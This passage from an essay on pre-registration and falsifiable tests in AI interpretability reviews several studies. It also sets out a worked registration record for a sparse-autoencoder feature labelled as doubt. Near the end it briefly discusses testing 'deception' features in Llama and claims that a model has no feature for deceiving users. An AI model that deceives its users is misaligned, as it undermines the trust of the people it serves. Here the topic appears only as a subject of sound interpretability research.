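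McCann acknowledges that the main network's three passes are no evidence for the explanation. The explanation was the trained network itself with a role written beside each part, so its weights matched automatically. The planned method for predicting the effects of components failed, giving a correlation of −0.22 with the measured effects. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions must mathematically equal the measured effects, apart from small numerical errors, so that test could no longer fail. The remaining test compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, which is little evidence of how the network computes them.

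The comparisons with other networks were real tests, and their failures led McCann to find that the networks hold much the same activations in differently rotated coordinates. An autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations very badly, but a single rotation largely fixed this. The same was true of nine separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-70m. However, in McCann's tables the four bars apply only to the bracket networks, so the work on Pythia had no comparable pass marks.

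McCann calls the thresholds pre-registered and says they come from an earlier "position piece". But that piece isn't in the paper's references, and McCann names no public or dated record, so we can't check that the thresholds were set in advance. McCann does disclose the changes to the plan, which is how we can tell that some of the passes are uninformative.

### Other predictions and their records

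Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, released the full history of a test on Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is how far a frame of reference has turned after a trip around a small loop in activation space. Richards predicted more of it on planes spanned by two active autoencoder features than on planes that combined an active feature with an inactive one. The planes with two active features had clearly less, which counted as a refutation under the registered rules. Without those rules, it would have been easy to write a paper about how meaning reduces holonomy, a conclusion Richards explicitly avoids.

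In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Bugaud tested 15 hypotheses about a mechanism in small recurrent networks, and 13 failed thresholds set in advance. One surviving prediction did well on 300 new networks. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) fixed a criterion that required a gradient-based method to predict the effect of removing a set of features better than a probe-based method. The gradient-based method met the criterion in all four models.

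Two other projects allow for a third outcome besides pass and fail. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscorable. It had also named seven results that would count against its predictions, and two of them occurred. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for the intermediate values in a model's calculations. It marked one registered test as unscorable because a sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This rule is sensible because a broken measurement is not evidence about the network either way.

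We can't estimate from these examples how often interpretability predictions fail in general, because there are too few of them and researchers who register any predictions are too unusual. But the examples do show that researchers can make predictions about features and circuits that are precise enough to be proved wrong.

The records differ in what they prove. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of when language models decline to answer, describes its own record as self-attested. The researchers stored a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The hash can show that the plan is unaltered, but showing when the plan existed requires an outside timestamp. The study's only outside timestamp is from a later stage, when some of the model's outputs already existed.

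*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) has a stronger record. The researchers filed their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before the confirmatory runs. They later disclosed that their code had left out a registered correction for multiple tests, and that applying it changed none of the verdicts. Readers could learn of the omission because they could compare the analysis with the plan.

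### A template for experiments that cost almost nothing

In June 2026 Vaccaro proposed a pre-registration template for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents. To show the need for one, Vaccaro tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the human tendency to shift estimates towards an irrelevant number. Varying the model, prompt, question and a few other choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and in others the estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

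Researchers use the template to record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for excluding responses and the main statistical test. They also state which analyses are confirmatory and what they tried beforehand, including how many prompts and models. Disclosing earlier attempts resembles James's candour, but the number of prompts tried is more useful to readers than an admission of what the researchers hoped for.

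Vaccaro quotes economists who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need registration more, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report only one. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, since it lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't show them the abandoned ones.

A harder objection is that researchers can run everything first and register the version that worked. Vaccaro admits that a template can't stop people from lying, though a record makes lying riskier. The problem is worse in interpretability than in medicine. When doctors register a trial, the patients' outcomes don't exist yet, but anyone can download a model and read its features before registering a prediction about them. Researchers can avoid this by testing predictions on something new, such as freshly written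 texts, a retrained autoencoder or another network. Bugaud's 300 new networks served this purpose. The *Natural Ungrokking* team set aside three random starts for a later replication and promised not to look at the results early.

For features and circuits, the template would also need to list the choices in the table above, the number of autoencoders the team had trained, and the number of features it had examined.

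### A label put to the test

Suppose a team has read the top-activating examples of a feature and thinks that it stands for doubt about a fact. The team files this record with a public registry:

- **Label:** The writer is unsure whether a factual claim is true.
- **Feature:** Number 20,417 in a named autoencoder at layer 12. It counts as active on a text if it exceeds 10% of its known maximum at any token.
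- **Texts:** Someone outside the team, who sees the label but not the feature's activations, will choose 100 texts that match the label and 100 near misses.
- **Pass mark for the label:** The feature is active on at least 80 matching texts and at most 20 near misses.
- **Pass mark for removal:** On 200 difficult questions, removing the feature lowers the share of answers that express doubt by at least 20 percentage points. Removing any of 20 random features that are about equally active has a smaller effect.
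- **History:** The team trained three autoencoders and read 60 features before choosing this one.

The near misses, like the decoys in a blinded test, have to closely resemble text that fits the label. For the label "doubt about a fact", one near miss is "I might go swimming later", which contains "might" but expresses no such doubt.

How a test is built matters as much as its pass mark. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of the test that Heap and colleagues used, in which a language model judges whether marked words fit a label. The runs covered 500 features of GPT-2 small, and the language models' average accuracy was 0.838. A rule that ignored the label and only counted the marked words reached 0.969, because texts that activated the feature tended to have a different number of marks from those that didn't. Chen found little sign that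 the language models had used such cues, but the test can't show that a label is good if a rule that never reads the label scores higher.

So the outsider in our example should match the two sets of texts for length and format. The team could also register two controls, scoring the same texts with another feature's label and with a simple rule such as "contains *might*, *perhaps* or *unsure*".

Now suppose these are the results.

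| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active on matching texts | At least 80 of 100 | 88 |
| Active on near misses | At most 20 of 100 | 11 |
| Fall in answers expressing doubt | At least 20 points | 4 points, from 60% to 56% |

The team's results support the claim that the feature is active when texts like these express doubt about a fact. They don't show that the model uses the feature to express doubt in its answers, but they don't rule this out either, since other features may take over when this one is removed.

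The team might then notice that the share fell by 23 points on the 30 medical questions. It should report this drop because it could be important. But the team found the drop by looking through subgroups, so it needs to test for it on a new set of medical questions before calling it confirmed.

If instead the feature were active on 47 near misses but removing it cut expressions of doubt by 29 points, the feature would clearly affect the model's answers, but the label would have the wrong scope or be wrong altogether. Perhaps "tentative wording" would fit all the texts, but that label would also need testing on fresh texts, because researchers would have drawn it from the old ones.

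### Room to explore

Nobody could have written that record without first examining features without a fixed hypothesis. Olah and Jermyn defended this kind of exploration in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024). They argue that researchers in a mature field can test one hypothesis against another because they know roughly which hypotheses are plausible, while interpretability researchers don't. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, so even careful testing of the list would not have found the right explanation.

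They also distrust summary numbers because the field is young and nobody knows yet which numbers track what matters. In their own work on a way of training autoencoders, they thought the statistics looked promising, but then they inspected the features and found that they had been misled. Jermyn, who had scored features blind for *Towards Monosemanticity*, was not arguing against measurement in general.

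One proposed alternative to statistical tests is to look for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex and detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke needed no error bars when he saw cells through a microscope, and his finding would have stood even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and not reported them.

This is a good argument that a striking pattern is real, but a much weaker one for a particular description of the pattern. The top examples for BERT's neuron 221 showed a real pattern in each text collection, but the pattern was different each time. Olah and Jermyn don't extend the argument to saliency maps, where the pattern may come from the picture, and they warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

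Fixed tests also affect whose ideas get a hearing. If no result can count against a popular method, the standing of its users matters more. An outsider with an odd idea can get attention by doing well on a test that everyone accepts. Such tests can also keep a field refining old methods, but a test that has stopped being useful is fairly easy to replace.

Researchers can both explore and test by reading half of the features or texts without a plan, writing down what they think they have found, and testing it on the half they haven't seen. Neel Nanda proposes a similar compromise in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which is to keep curiosity-driven research but ground it in empirical tests. Vaccaro points out that an unexpected finding gains credibility if researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study.

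Requiring registration makes most sense for claims that other people will rely on, such as the claim that a model contains no feature for deceiving its users. Requiring it for everything would be a mistake. The discovery of the rotated coordinates, for example, came from following up a failure, a step no plan could have included.

### Passing with the wrong category

A registered test can still pass when the label is wrong. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) notes that registration doesn't guarantee that a test measures what its name suggests (construct validity).

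The first Othello study could have registered the predictions that a nonlinear probe would identify black and white discs and that editing the board representation it found would change the model's predicted moves. Both predictions would have passed easily, but the study would still have missed that the model represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

A test can show that a category is wrong only if a rival category predicts a different result. Before suppressing Berg and colleagues' "deception" features, for example, a team could register a prediction about whether Llama will still deny having a body. The result would help to show whether the features relate to honesty or to the assistant's script.

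Someone still has to think of the rival, and the person who proposed the label may not be the best choice. In the example about doubt, if a colleague thinks the feature only tracks tentative wording, the team could ask that colleague to choose the near misses.
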